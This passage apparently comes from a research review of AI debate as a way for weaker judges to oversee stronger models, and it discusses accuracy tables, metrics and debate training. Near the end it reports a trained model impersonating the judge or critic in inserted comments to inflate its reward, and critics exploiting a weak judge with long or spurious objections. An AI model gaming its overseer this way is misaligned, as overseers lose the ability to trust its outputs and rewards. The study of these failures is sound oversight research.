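| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

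A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it rewards balanced verdicts, even random ones. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept solutions, so it could score lower than debate even if it left judges no worse informed.

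Elasky and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure, whatever share of solutions it accepts. Debate's gains on the first three pairings were 14.3, 14.0 and 13.1 points in balanced accuracy, and 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in plain accuracy. Debate therefore helped on both measures, but its gain on the programming problems was about half as large in plain accuracy.

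The critic corrected different mistakes in different judges. When Qwen3.5-35B was given the critic's opening statement along with the solution, it accepted wrong solutions 35 percentage points less often than with the solution alone, and right ones about as often. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right solutions, and with the statement it accepted them 33 percentage points more often.

The later speeches added nothing measurable. On the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique is therefore enough for this purpose and takes less compute, and the gains come from a second opinion rather than an exchange of arguments. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 raised a related objection, that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to an adversary.

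### Does the critic's skill explain which pairings benefit?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

Both conditions held for the three successful pairings and failed for the other two. The GPT-OSS critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Among the reviewed debates that ended in a correct verdict, judges worked through the solution themselves in 91% to 100% for the successful pairings, but in 31% and 53% for the other two.

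Five pairings are too few to establish such a rule. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a measurement unrelated to debate would rank the three successful ones highest one time in ten. The researchers also looked at the judges' general ability and at how much better each model was at checking solutions than writing them, and neither fit. Trying several measurements makes a chance fit more likely. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the data can't show whether each condition matters separately.

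The first condition also follows partly from arithmetic, because if a judge simply adopts the critic's verdict, its gain over judging alone must equal the critic's lead over it. On the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critics. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may mostly be accepting the critics' verdicts without checking them. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong, although the critic's mistakes probably fall on harder problems.

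Better evidence for the explanation comes from changing the judge while keeping the same debates. The researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the debaters' own model, and they also tried a simpler prompt without instructions to be sceptical:

| Judge and prompt | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
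| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate's score hardly changed, but its lead shrank because the judge did better without a critic, which is consistent with the explanation. Half of the original 14-point gain on this pairing therefore depended on a prompt that made the baseline worse.

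In June 2026, the researchers added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics, each with more than 700 problems:

| Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy for all three pairings, clearly for the first two. But in consultancy, judges who heard the proposer defend its solution did worse than judges who saw only the solution. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped one pairing, made no real difference to another and lowered the score of the last. Whether debate worked for GPT-OSS on these problems therefore depends on the baseline.

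### A second consultant as a control for compute

Debate also uses more compute than consultancy, because the critic reads the solution and writes about it. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first, would help as much as a critic. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points with Qwen3.5-122B and its judge (interval −1.5 to 5.6) and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller Qwen pairing.

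More one-sided argument is therefore no substitute for a critic on these problems, but the control leaves other uses of the compute untested. The second consultant did not discuss the first solution, and the judge gave a separate verdict on each, so each solution was judged only once. A closer control would use the critic's tokens on the original solution. The judge could give several independent verdicts and take the majority, or the proposer could review its own work before defending it.

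The experiment with the larger judge includes one such comparison. Qwen3.5-122B scored 80.1 when it judged the bare solutions. When it served as critic instead, and the smaller model judged after reading the critic's opening, the score was 84.6. Both setups use the large model once to check a solution, but the prompts differ and the second setup needs an extra call to the small model. The researchers did not run the second-consultant control on ARC-AGI-2, where two of the three original gains occurred.

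### Recording what judges believed beforehand

A judge who answers correctly after a debate may already have had the right answer before it. Carro and colleagues therefore asked people for an answer and a confidence level, showed them one debate or consultancy, and asked again. Comparing the two responses shows how many people changed their minds and in which direction.

One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

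They collected 507 human judgements in five conditions. In two of them, participants discussed the question after the debate, either with other people or with two models. Accuracies in percent were:

| Condition | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | none |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | none |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6 | 58.4 | none |
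| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The 16-point rise in the second row is statistically significant (p = 2.8%), but it probably overstates the effect. That group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, and a group that starts with unusually many wrong answers tends to improve when asked again. No group answered twice without reading anything in between, so the study has no equivalent of revision without peers. The percentages imply groups of 92, 127 and 105 people for the three conditions that asked the same question before and after a debate. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points before rounding.

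The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Judges were 9 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but the groups had 92 and 80 people, so the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

Discussion after the debate added little. A confidence-weighted vote scored 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure in the study, but the researchers calculated the vote by grouping answers they had already collected.

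Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, which left little to correct. To give models false beliefs, the researchers instructed them to answer from a mistaken point of view. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.1% before debate and 8.1% after. But the prompt also told models to change their view if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that stayed wrong may have been following its instructions rather than failing to see the better argument.

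These questions are hard because they require unfamiliar facts rather than long reasoning. The human results therefore show that debate can correct false beliefs about facts, but they provide little evidence about whether debate would help someone find an error in a proof.

### The reward for telling the truth

A judge who completely trusts a mostly truthful model will usually be right, but gives the model no reason to stay truthful. Such a judge can score well with current models. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of GSM8K questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time.

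Their alternative to judge accuracy, the comparison of rewards for true and false answers, is called the agent score difference:

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and p(false) is the probability it gives when the model argues for a falsehood. They come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1.

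Suppose a model chooses the right answer 90% of the time. The trusting judge gives both true and false answers a probability of 1, so the ASD is zero. A more careful judge gives true answers 0.8 and false ones 0.4. Its ASD is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model does better by telling the truth. But the careful judge gives the right answer an average probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.90 for the trusting judge. Ranking the judges by this average would favour the trusting judge, which gives the model no incentive to tell the truth.

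The two measures agree when identical debaters speak simultaneously in a debate. The transcript is the same whichever side a debater takes, so any probability lost by the false answer goes to the true one. The distinction between the measures matters for one-sided methods such as consultancy.

In their GSM8K test, the researchers used a version of the score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, a single argument without questions from the judge 1.23, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Letting the judge question a consultant removed most of the incentive to be truthful. Debate's lead over the judge alone is much smaller than this effect, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

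The researchers generated the false arguments in this test by telling models to argue for a wrong answer. A model that had learned to lie for a reward might argue more convincingly, which would lower the ASD.

### What changes when debaters train to win

Every test of untrained debaters is limited as evidence about judged debate, because the case for judged debate concerns models that a developer has trained to win. Such training reinforces whatever persuades the judge. A trick that appears in one reply out of a thousand hardly affects the results of a test of untrained models, but a training process that rewards it will make it common. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* therefore describes its results as only a proxy for debate as a training method.

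Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model learns from rewards that another model assigns. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Developers use model judges where no script can check the work. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of code that should be maintainable as well as pass its tests.

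The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the share of favourable ones was the reward. In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned the remaining share. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that took its rewards directly from them:

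| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems, % |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| Reference answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. The results after accuracy peaked matter more in practice, because a developer without reference answers cannot tell when to stop training. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was included, and the judge remained reliable for much longer.

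The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. A critic told to confirm correct solutions often did so at first, but rarely by the end, because it earned more by objecting. Elasky and colleagues' results may therefore not apply to training, since their critic was free to agree and had no reward for winning.

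Rebuttals made no difference in tests of untrained debaters. But when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal by the proposer kept the judge more reliable and raised the model's accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the model, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. The runs by Kenton and colleagues without word limits show that a critic can also exploit the judge on harder problems. Solutions can therefore improve while the judge becomes less reliable, and an experiment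 that reports only one of the two can mislead.

The paper's 99.87% probability that debate is better overstates the certainty of the 2-point difference in peak accuracy. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes the figure overconfident. It also pools four debate runs with different settings and compares them with three baseline runs.

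Compute was also unequal. Debate needs a critique for each solution and took more training steps to reach its peak. It also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. At any given step, the debate-trained solver had therefore received much less training than the baseline, which could by itself delay reward hacking. But this may not fully explain the difference, because the solver seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and still did not impersonate the judge late in training. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of solver updates would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.
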